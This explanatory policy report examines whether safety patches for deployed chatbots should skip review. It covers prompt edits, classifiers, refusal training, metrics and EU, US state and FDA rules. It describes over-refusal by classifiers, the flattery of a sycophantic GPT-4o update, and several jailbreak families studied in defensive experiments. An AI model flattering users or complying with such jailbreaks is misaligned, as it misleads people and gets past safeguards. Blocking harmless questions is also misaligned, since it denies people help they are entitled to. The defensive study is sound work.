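# Fast-tracking safety patches for deployed language models

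## What a safety patch changes, and what a fast track would skip

A safety patch is a change that a developer makes to a language model already in use, or to the software around it, to reduce a risk. Developers need safety patches because people keep finding ways to get harmful answers out of models that passed their tests before release. A fast track is a rule or practice that lets safety patches reach users with less prior review than other updates, usually with a review afterwards.

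A developer can change several parts of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The main part is the model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that produces every answer. The developer also adds a system prompt before each conversation, containing standing instructions that most users never see. Many developers also run safety classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that read requests or answers and block those that score as harmful. All of this normally runs on machines the developer controls, so users get a change without installing anything, and often without knowing about it.

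### The case for being able to act quickly

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made an early case for preparing to restrict a deployed model at short notice. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers because the testing tools were young, the range of possible uses was enormous, and some risks appear only when a model interacts with hostile users or other software. Users also learn to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to tools.

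Their toolkit has five kinds of restriction: blocking or approving particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting features (for example, by filtering its outputs), forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. These fit into a four-stage process borrowed from computer security: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger a restriction, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. The scheme works only while the developer controls access, because such restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024), a short summary of the paper, added that the framework was no "silver bullet".

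Most of the tools on this list are restrictions, such as a limit on prompts per hour, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The list also includes retraining a model to remove a dangerous capability, which alters its answers. O'Brien and colleagues themselves named small model updates that skip risk assessment as a possible source of danger. Their argument for restricting a model quickly therefore does not automatically apply to modifying one quickly.

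### One flaw, five responses

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, but answers in full when someone writes the question as a page from a Victorian housekeeping manual. The trick is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and people have started sharing it online.

The simplest response is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to withhold such instructions whatever the literary form, which can take effect within hours. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, OpenAI staff concluded by Sunday that something was wrong and edited the system prompt late that night, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But a new line is included in every conversation, so it can also affect answers unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix.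 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction asking for shorter answers, which Anthropic added to its programming tool, Claude Code, in April 2026. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it. A safety instruction would be added in the same place and could have the same kind of side effect.

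Deleting a line from a system prompt is easy once somebody has noticed the harm. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, immediately reverted an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users had been able to spot the instruction because xAI leaves its system prompts open to inspection.

A developer with a safety classifier can adjust the classifier instead. It scores each exchange, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests framed as housekeeping manuals, but also more questions from people who only want to know which products they should never mix. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their threshold so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of conversations in the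 WildChat dataset.

Retraining the classifier takes longer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak and the classifier is trained on them. Building the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes an hour or two, though deployment can add days. Overall, the company estimated that adjusting its classifiers would often take 1 to 10 days, while responding to attacks that need a new kind of defence would take weeks or months. Carefully changing what a classifier blocks can also be slow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, retraining and checking to let more harmless biology questions through.

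Replacing the classifier doesn't change how the model answers the requests that pass it, so a bad classifier can only block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. The developer can undo the change by restoring the old classifier.

With a fallback, a less capable model answers a request that the classifier flags, so the user gets an answer instead of a refusal. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A file or a search result can trigger the switch as well as a typed message. A mistaken flag does less harm this way, but the user still gets a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is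 protein?" once sent its author to a weaker model. Fallback suits dangers that only the strongest models pose, so it would do little about the housekeeping manual if the weaker model knows the same household chemistry.

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer collects prompts in the style of the manual, pairs them with refusals and trains the model further until it declines them. The model uses the same weights to write recipes, computer code and advice on poisoning, so a side effect can appear in any answer. Training changes can also interact. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, often merged many small changes that staff had tested separately. Its early assessment of the sycophantic update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. The company had released five major updates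 to that model in about a year. An urgent fix could move faster, but retraining is slower than editing a prompt.

Undoing a change to a model's weights means rolling back to the previous version, which took OpenAI around 24 hours. Unlike most rollbacks, rolling back a safety patch also brings back the flaw it was meant to fix. The same happens when a developer deletes a safety line or restores an old classifier.

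Finally, the developer can withdraw the feature or the whole model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, though O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI temporarily disabled the Grok bot on X in July 2025, 16 hours after an update had pulled in obsolete instructions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* mentions that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Shutting down an established model can break other companies' products and drive customers to competitors, and in some industries it could cost lives. But it gives the developer time to work on a fix, as in one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, where a company cuts off all access and restores it only after building and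 testing the fix.

| Response | What changes | Time to take effect | Where side effects can appear | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Standing instructions | Hours | Every conversation | Delete the line |
| New classifier threshold | Score at which the system blocks | Minutes to hours (estimate) | Requests scoring near the threshold | Reset the number |
| Classifier retraining | The separate filtering model | Often 1–10 days | Which requests the system blocks | Restore the old classifier |
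| Fallback | Which model answers flagged requests | Hours to days (estimate), if a classifier and a weaker model are in place | Quality of answers to flagged requests | Switch off the rerouting |
| Refusal training | The model's weights | Days to months (estimate) | Any answer | Restore the old weights, about a day at OpenAI |
| Withdrawal | Access | Hours | All users, and products built on the model | Restore access; customers may have left |

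### The checks before release

OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode describes the checks a ChatGPT update normally went through in spring 2025. Staff ran the candidate on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experts spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put them through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model. After that, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

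The sycophantic update passed OpenAI's review. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it set aside some expert testers' remarks that the model "felt" slightly off. Full review can also miss problems, and a fast track loses only the protection that the skipped checks would have provided.

After its trouble with the shorter answers, Anthropic promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, with staff removing lines one at a time to see what each does. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get a soak period (a stretch of running before wider release) and a gradual rollout. Developers can test a new classifier through shadow deployment, in which it scores live traffic but blocks nothing, and the developer counts what it would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final system and found a flag rate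 of 0.05%. Anthropic has also given government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards before they went live. Documentation comes last and can be thin. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update, and afterwards promised to publish known limitations even for incremental updates.

A fast track would cut some of these checks more than others. The developer would still have to confirm that the patch stops the housekeeping manual, since otherwise there is no reason to release it. The developer could run a small set of capability and regression tests before release and the rest afterward. A staged rollout, which gives an update to a small share of users first and widens it if nothing goes wrong, is awkward for a safety patch because everyone else can still use the jailbreak. A fast track would probably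 compress the rollout to hours or drop it, and do the same with shadow deployment and soak periods. Outside testing and full documentation would move to the weeks after release. Publishing details later has some benefit when they would teach more people the jailbreak.

By Anthropic's figures, skipping the evaluation of a retrained classifier would save an hour or two in a process that can take days. Cutting staged rollouts and soak periods would save more time, but developers use them to find out how a patch affects ordinary users.

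### How to measure a patch

The attack success rate is the share of attempted jailbreaks that obtain the harmful answer. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on one of its models. About 8,600 (86%) succeeded without classifiers, and about 440 (4.4%) succeeded with them. These rates apply to the attacks in the test set, and people who invent new attacks may succeed more often.

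A false positive is a harmless request that a safety classifier flags as harmful. If the classifier flags 5 of 1,000 harmless requests, the false positive rate is 0.5%. Anthropic reported that its first generation of these classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million. Its later system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 per million.

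Over-refusal is broader because it includes every harmless request that the model or a classifier declines or blocks. If the classifier blocks 5 of those 1,000 harmless requests and the model declines 15 others, the false positive rate is still 0.5%, but the over-refusal rate is 2%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Only 250 of the 450 prompts in XSTest, a common test, are safe, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts refusals among those 250 alone.

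A regression is something the system did correctly before an update and does worse after it. Suppose the old version answered 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 820. The new version may have gained 50 correct answers and lost 30, and those 30 are regressions, 3.75% of what used to work. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) call these losses negative flips and look for them in updates to freely downloadable models. On one small programming test, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems that qualified for the comparison, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of them. In another case, a model that had named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth named the howler monkey after an update. These were general upgrades, so the counts don't measure how often safety patches cause regressions,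 but they show why a developer has to compare answers one by one.

### Purpose and effect

Anthropic used two of these measures to test its quick retraining method. Staff took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Measuring only the attacks would have missed that increase. The company thought that more examples of harmless biology in the training data would probably correct it.

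A rise in refusals does not show that a system has become safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. This rate had almost no correlation (−0.032) with how often a model complied with harmful requests. Airavata, which refused the most harmless prompts, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Because the paper compares different models, it does not show what tightening one particular model would do, but it does show that a stricter model is not necessarily safer.

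The patch for the housekeeping manual could fail in several ways. It might block the request when it is written as a Victorian manual but not when it is written as a ship's log. It might also stop the chatbot from warning a parent never to mix bleach and ammonia, which would create a new danger. A fast track has to sort updates before they are released. At that point, the developer knows what a patch is meant to do, but most of the evidence of what it actually does comes from the checks that the fast track would shorten or postpone.

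## The argument for a fast track, the objections, and the rules in force

The argument for a fast track is that delaying a safety patch can do harm. Once people are sharing the Victorian housekeeping manual online, each day of review gives anyone another day to use it to learn how to make a toxic gas. More people may also learn the trick while the developer tests the fix. By contrast, users lose little if an ordinary update, such as one that makes the chatbot better at spreadsheets, arrives two weeks late.

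Lengthy review also discourages developers from making small fixes promptly. If every release takes two weeks of testing, staff will save up one-line corrections and release them together, which leaves each flaw open for longer and makes a bad release harder to diagnose. OpenAI's sycophantic update, which merged several changes, illustrates the risk of combining them.

Rules about updates can make this worse. If a rule requires an assessment only when a developer changes something, a developer can avoid the assessment by leaving a known flaw unfixed. This is probably the best argument for treating safety patches differently, because even a conscientious company will put off work that the rules make burdensome.

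### The objections

The developer decides which updates to call "safety" updates, and it has an incentive to apply the label broadly because those updates would face a shorter queue. A company could describe an instruction like Grok's about Musk and Trump as protection against unfair claims. Most cases would be less blatant. For example, almost any gain in accuracy could be called a safety improvement, since a more accurate model gives bad medical advice less often.

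An honest safety label may still cover only part of an update. Retraining a model to refuse the housekeeping manual produces new weights, and staff who are retraining anyway will be tempted to include the programming data they were saving for the next release. Bundling is a much bigger worry with refusal training than with a prompt edit, because outsiders can read a new line in a system prompt, but nobody can tell from a set of weights which changes were for safety. A fast track could accept only updates that change one component for one purpose, though with weights, outsiders would largely have to trust the developer's account.

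A patch can also reduce the risk it targets but increase another, as when the chatbot stops warning parents about bleach and ammonia. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers, training a model on examples of its own bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. The developer would then see fewer failures in its tests without knowing whether the model had improved.

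Another objection is that haste makes mistakes more likely. Staff write an urgent patch when they only partly understand the attack, perhaps over a weekend and with journalists calling, and a fast track would remove some of the checks that catch their mistakes. A hurried software release can do great damage. One faulty update from CrowdStrike, which makes security software, crashed 8.5 million computers.

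### A rough rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows how the arguments trade off. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. The developer should ship the patch before review if

h × e × T > p × c × D

where

- h is the harm the flaw does each day;
- e is the share of that harm the patch removes;
- T is the number of days the review takes;
- p is the chance that the patch has a defect the review would have caught;
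- c is the harm the defect does each day;
- D is the number of days until someone finds the defect and reverses the patch.

The left side is the harm the patch prevents by arriving T days early. The right side is the expected harm from skipping the review. It excludes defects that the review would have missed, because those would have reached users either way.

Suppose the flaw does 10 units of harm a day, the patch removes 90% of it, and the review takes 14 days. Shipping before the review then prevents 10 × 0.9 × 14 = 126 units of harm. Suppose the patch also has a 20% chance of introducing a defect that does 50 units of harm a day. If the developer takes 5 days to find and reverse the defect, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 × 5 = 50 units, so the developer should ship first. If it takes 30 days, the expected harm is 300 units, so the developer should review first. The expected harm from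 the defect equals the harm prevented by shipping first if finding and reversing the defect takes 12.6 days.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices a patch's mistake. If a patch makes the chatbot refuse to discuss any recipe containing vinegar, users will complain the same day, but if it removes a warning about bleach, a parent who needed the warning won't know it is missing and so won't report it.

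A fast track usually comes with a promise to do the review after release, which should cap D. If the developer starts the same 14-day review on the day of release and needs one more day to roll back, a defect that the review can catch lasts at most 15 days. The expected cost is then 150, still more than 126.

| Case | T | D | Harm prevented by shipping first | Expected cost of a defect | Better choice |
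|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints or monitoring reveal the defect quickly | 14 | 5 | 126 | 50 | Ship |
| Only the later review reveals it | 14 | 15 | 126 | 150 | Review first |
| Nobody acts on it for a month | 14 | 30 | 126 | 300 | Review first |
| Only the later review reveals it, but review is short | 2 | 3 | 18 | 30 | Review first |
| Only the later review reveals it, and review is long | 28 | 29 | 252 | 290 | Review first |

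Shipping first does worse in the last row, despite the long review, because a longer review also leaves a defect in place for longer if nothing else reveals it. With these numbers, the patch prevents 9 units of harm a day, while the possible defect would add 10 a day on average. Shipping first therefore reduces total harm only if complaints or monitoring find the defect sooner than the review does. If the chance of a defect were 10% instead of 20%, shipping first would be better in every row except the one where nobody acts for a month.

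The rule's biggest omission is a third option, withdrawing the feature while staff review the fix. Over the 14 days, waiting with the flaw open causes 140 units of harm. The figure for shipping at once is 64 units if the developer reverses any defect within 5 days, made up of 14 units that the patch doesn't prevent and 50 from a possible defect. The loss from withdrawing the feature is 14 times what users lose in a day without it, so withdrawal is the best of the three if they lose less than about 4.6 units a day.

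That will often be true of a narrow feature but rarely of a whole chatbot that other companies have built products on. As a compromise, the developer could block every question about household chemicals for two weeks, but that block would itself be a crude safety patch, and a parent asking about bleach would get no answer.

The rule also depends on the patch continuing to work. If people rewrite the housekeeping manual as a ship's log after three days and the patch misses it, shipping first prevents only 27 units of harm instead of 126. That is less than the expected harm from a defect, even if the developer rolls the patch back in 5 days. A rollback also reopens the flaw. A 20% chance of a rollback on day 5 lowers the original 126 to about 110, which doesn't change the decision in that case but could in a closer one.

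Putting everything in one unit also requires someone to decide how many refused chemistry questions are as bad as one poisoning, and a small chance of a mass-casualty attack could outweigh everything else in the sum. Scales that grade jailbreaks by severity could help estimate h, but a developer would still have to guess p and c during an incident. The developer would also choose every number in the calculation that determines whether it may skip its own review. An outside body could at least set some of these numbers beforehand, or require evidence from earlier patches.

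### What 143 changelogs contain

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises an analysis of what developers' updates are for, by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. The analysis covered 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers list what an update changes, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of "systemic risk" in EU rules. The term roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

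They found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security measures. The updates also raised accuracy over the first releases by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning tasks.

The 61.1% is the share of updates of a kind that could raise risk. The researchers did not measure how many actually did. That group includes wider deployment, so the launch of an existing chatbot on another kind of phone could be counted with a large gain in capability.

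The 4.8% figure may underestimate how often developers patch for safety, because companies can adjust a filter or a system prompt without announcing it in a changelog. The period also ended before Anthropic described its quick retraining of classifiers. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143 (87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%), so the researchers must have used a different denominator, perhaps because some changelogs contained several updates.

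The 4.8% figure is weak evidence that heavy review discourages safety fixes, because The Future Society also reports that updates in general mostly avoided oversight and comprehensive assessment. Outside review is unlikely to be the reason safety updates were rare if updates of any kind received little of it.

The organisation proposes three levels of scrutiny. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or take a model to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. The organisation says safety enhancements "should be encouraged" but doesn't specify how much review they would get. It does argue that updates which "genuinely reduce risks" shouldn't face the same hurdles as updates that transform what a model can do.

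Establishing that a patch genuinely improves safety takes the kind of testing that a lighter process would cut. The Future Society recognises part of the problem, warning that updates could "sneak in" large capability gains without proper review. It wants clear thresholds for reassessment, public documentation of every model change, and monitoring of how models behave after updates. Those measures would help against false labels and bundled changes, but less against unexpected side effects from a correctly labelled patch, which monitoring would catch only after release.

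### What the EU, California and New York require

The rules on model updates in the EU, California and New York contain no separate route for changes that reduce risk, and they differ a good deal in how much they would delay such changes.

The European Commission's Code is the most demanding, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and requires developers that sign to write a Model Report explaining why the risks from their model are acceptable. A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse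 the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

Whether a safety patch triggers this is debatable. The Code's examples of a trigger include a material change in a model's "propensities" (its tendencies) through further training. Refusal training is meant to change a tendency, so on a literal reading, enough of it requires a full assessment first, even if the model becomes safer. On the other hand, a change that only lowers the risk doesn't undermine an explanation of why the risk is acceptable. Under its recitals, the Code should also be interpreted to serve the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A stricter classifier threshold probably wouldn't trigger the requirement on either reading.

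Ignoring a flaw has consequences under the Code, which partly answers the complaint that rules reward neglect. A serious incident or near miss can also require the developer to submit a new report within a reasonable time. If the risk has become unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead. This amounts to withdrawing the feature while staff review the fix.

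The closest the Code comes to a fast track is an extension for paperwork. A developer can deliver a Model Report, or an update to one, up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The extension does not depend on the purpose of the change, and the developer still has to do the risk assessment first.

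The Future Society saw a possible model for lighter review in the Code's treatment of "safely derived models". The final text uses the term "similarly safe or safer models" and compares a model with a "safe reference model". The newer model qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

- the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases;
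- the developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, to expect a material increase in the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies for a given risk has fewer duties. For example, the developer need not give outside evaluators free access for monitoring that risk, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly report. But the Code does not list qualifying as an exception to the assessment required before a deliberate change.

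The test would also work poorly for safety patches. There must be no reasonable grounds to believe that a reference model's risks are unacceptable, so if a jailbreak made the current version's risks unacceptable, that version couldn't serve as the reference for the patch that fixes it. The benchmark condition tests for increases in capability, so it would detect a hidden upgrade in a patch but not a loss of chemistry ability or new refusals of harmless chemistry questions.

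California's SB 53 requires much less before release. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

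The section doesn't set a waiting period or require anyone's approval, so a developer could publish the report and ship the patch at the same time. Large developers also write their own safety frameworks, which describe how they determine when a model has been modified enough to need a report. A company could apparently add a fast track to its framework, as long as it published the change with a justification within 30 days and then followed its own rules. Many safety patches may not reach the threshold. A new system prompt or an adjusted classifier doesn't change the model's weights, and it would be hard to call one line of instructions a substantial modification.

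A developer may redact a published report to protect public safety, so it needn't print instructions for the jailbreak it has just fixed. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That would deter some dishonest uses of the word "safety", but only in claims about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the transparency report requirement wasn't in the original New York law and mirrors California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the frontier-developer rules don't cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models. A small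 company that changes the system prompt of its own customer-service bot would therefore not have to produce a report.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, uses the same phrase, "substantially modified version", and again leaves large developers to explain how they apply it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply to reporting, and the developer can release a fix at any time. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so a fast track written into a framework would have some legal force.

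The housekeeping manual would probably fall outside these duties. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form. In both states, a developer facing an everyday jailbreak is mostly free to decide how much review a patch gets.

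### Approving the change in advance

US medical regulators can also save time by approving a change before anyone needs it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance for makers of medical devices with AI software. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the plan includes a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their likely effects.

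The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A change outside the plan still needs FDA review if it normally would. For example, the plan for software that marks possible tumours on X-rays might let the maker retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that the retrained version finds at least as many tumours on a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. An update that made the software look for broken ribs would need a new application.

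The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance, issued on August 18, 2025, makes recommendations and creates no legally enforceable duties. A change control plan also differs from a changes-being-effected supplement, a filing that lets a drug maker put certain changes into use before the FDA approves them. Under a change control plan, the FDA approves the method first, and the maker still runs the agreed tests before each release.

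Such a plan would answer several objections to a fast track. It lists the permitted changes and the results they must achieve, so a developer couldn't get an update through just by calling it a safety patch. A capability upgrade bundled with the patch would fall outside the plan. Staff would also have chosen the tests and limits before an emergency put them under time pressure.

Retraining a classifier looks like the best candidate for a fast track. The plan could let a developer add variations of a newly reported jailbreak to the classifier's training data without changing the main model. It could require a lower success rate for attacks held out of training and cap the increase in false positives on a fixed set of harmless questions. In Anthropic's test of quick retraining, false positives on advanced biology questions rose by 3.6 percentage points. A one-point cap would have sent that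 patch to full review or back to the staff who trained it, while a five-point cap would have let it through. The regulator would therefore have to decide how many harmless biology questions it was willing to see blocked.

A new classifier threshold would be even easier to specify, as a permitted range with the same cap, and so would switching off a feature. System prompt edits are harder to specify. A plan could limit the length of a new instruction and name the tests it must pass, but Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short would have qualified under a plan that named only the tests Anthropic first ran.

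Refusal training fits this kind of plan worst. The X-ray software has one job, and its maker can measure how well it does it before and after an update. A chatbot has no such limit on its uses, and new weights can alter any answer, so a plan would need tests for recipes, computer code, medical advice and whatever else people use it for. A developer could narrow the permitted change, for example by limiting the number of training examples and requiring answers to thousands of unrelated questions to stay the same. That might work for small corrections, but a plan with enough tests to be reassuring starts to resemble the full review it was supposed to replace.

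It is also unclear who would approve a plan. California and New York don't approve models before release, so a developer there could only publish a plan in its own framework and promise to follow it. In the EU, the Model Report must already describe in general terms how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans for future versions. The AI Office could ask for exact limits and tests in the same document, but the Code would need a new provision to let a developer who meets them skip the assessment that comes before a deliberate change.

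Even an approved plan would cover only the attacks and fixes its writers had thought of. If an attack calls for a new kind of defence, the developer can't have described that defence or chosen tests for it in advance, so the patch would have to go through ordinary review. In the meantime, the developer would need another way to limit the harm, such as restricting access.

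## Experiments on quick fixes outside the model: classifiers and added prefixes

Researchers have tested several kinds of safety patches that don't change the model's weights, measuring how many attacks each one stops and some of its side effects. Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, and its effects need separate evidence.

### Learning an attack from one example

People have publicly broken some of the best defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested how well a developer could block an attack after seeing it only once or a few times.

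The researchers used six families of jailbreak: automatic rewording, requests hidden in other tasks, appeals to change the model's rules, long strings of examples, gradual conversations, and coded text. They ran each family on 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defence to learn from. They then tested the defence with the same attack on 100 different requests, and with an altered version of the attack on another 100. If the Victorian housekeeping manual were one of the families, the developer would first see someone use it to ask about toxic gas. The first test would use the manual to ask about other dangerous things, and the second would turn the manual into a ship's log.

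The target models were GPT-4o and two small, freely downloadable models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers placed Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, in front of each model to check the user's prompt before it reached the model. All of these systems are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

One example isn't enough to train a classifier, so the researchers had a language model write about 1,000 variants for each family. The model summarised the trick in the example, then applied it to a different harmful request. Some variants failed. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked about building an emergency warning signal from household items. If a developer labels a variant like that as an attack, the classifier learns to block a harmless question.

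Peng and colleagues tried five defences:

- **Search patterns.** A language model reads each known attack and writes a pattern that matches its text. If the pattern misses the attack or matches a harmless prompt, the model gets the error back and tries again, up to five times. The system then blocks any prompt that matches any of the successful patterns.
- **A fine-tuned classifier.** The researchers combine 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants with the same number of harmless prompts and train Llama Guard further on the mixture. They then reset its threshold so that the system refuses as often as it did before.
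- **A similarity classifier.** A small model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar prompts similar numbers. A simple statistical method (logistic regression) learns to separate the attacks from the harmless prompts, and each harmless prompt counts five times as much as an attack.
- **Examples for the classifier to read.** For each new prompt, the system finds the five most similar known attacks and shows them to Llama Guard, which needs no further training.
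- **A reminder for the main model.** A language model writes a short reminder about ethical principles for each known attack. It revises the reminder until the main model refuses the attack but still answers a similar harmless prompt. The system later adds these reminders to new prompts that resemble the attacks.

Resetting the threshold matters because any classifier can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. Suppose a classifier blocks 60 of 100 attacks and 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts. With a lower threshold, it might block 90 attacks and 80 harmless prompts, although it has learned nothing about the new attack. If a retrained classifier blocks 90 attacks and still only 10 harmless prompts, it has become better at telling them apart. The researchers reset the threshold only for the fine-tuned classifier, so they didn't compare all five defences at the same refusal rate.

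The fine-tuned classifier was the best of the five. Given one example from each attack family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. If 500 of 1,000 attempts had succeeded before, about 2 familiar attacks or 32 altered ones would succeed afterward. Search patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their advantage when the attack changed.

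Most of the fine-tuned classifier's strength came from the variants. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both familiar and altered ones, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. This helps developers who need a fast patch, because computers can write thousands of variants while staff work on something else. Writing the variants with the strongest available model instead of the weakest lowered attack success by about another 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

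### Different questions, different error rates

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, but the fine-tuned classifier increased refusals only slightly. The researchers measured this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They had also used WildChat prompts to train the classifier and set its threshold, and they acknowledged that this probably explained part of the good result. The prompts had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so they probably included few borderline questions, such as a parent asking which cleaning products produce a dangerous gas.

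Anthropic's later work gives a better idea of how much the choice of questions matters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers that learn from a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless subjects in ordinary language. A language model writes training examples for each subject, and software then rewords them, translates them and adds known jailbreak techniques. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it.

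The paper's best results come from different versions and are easy to combine by mistake. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, produced the 0.38-point rise in refusals and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader range of weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

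The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With the usual margin of error, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The same classifiers made mistakes much more often on chemistry. They blocked an extra 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry and 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test. They blocked only 1.50% of easier exam questions.

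Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month. That figure includes queries that were harmful, so the false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05% and may have been lower. When they measured a system of the older design alongside the new ones, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the apparent drop in unnecessary refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, therefore came from earlier changes or differences in measurement rather than from the new design.

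| Classifiers | Requests | Refused, flagged or wrongly blocked | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | Claude traffic | About 44% | 440,000 |
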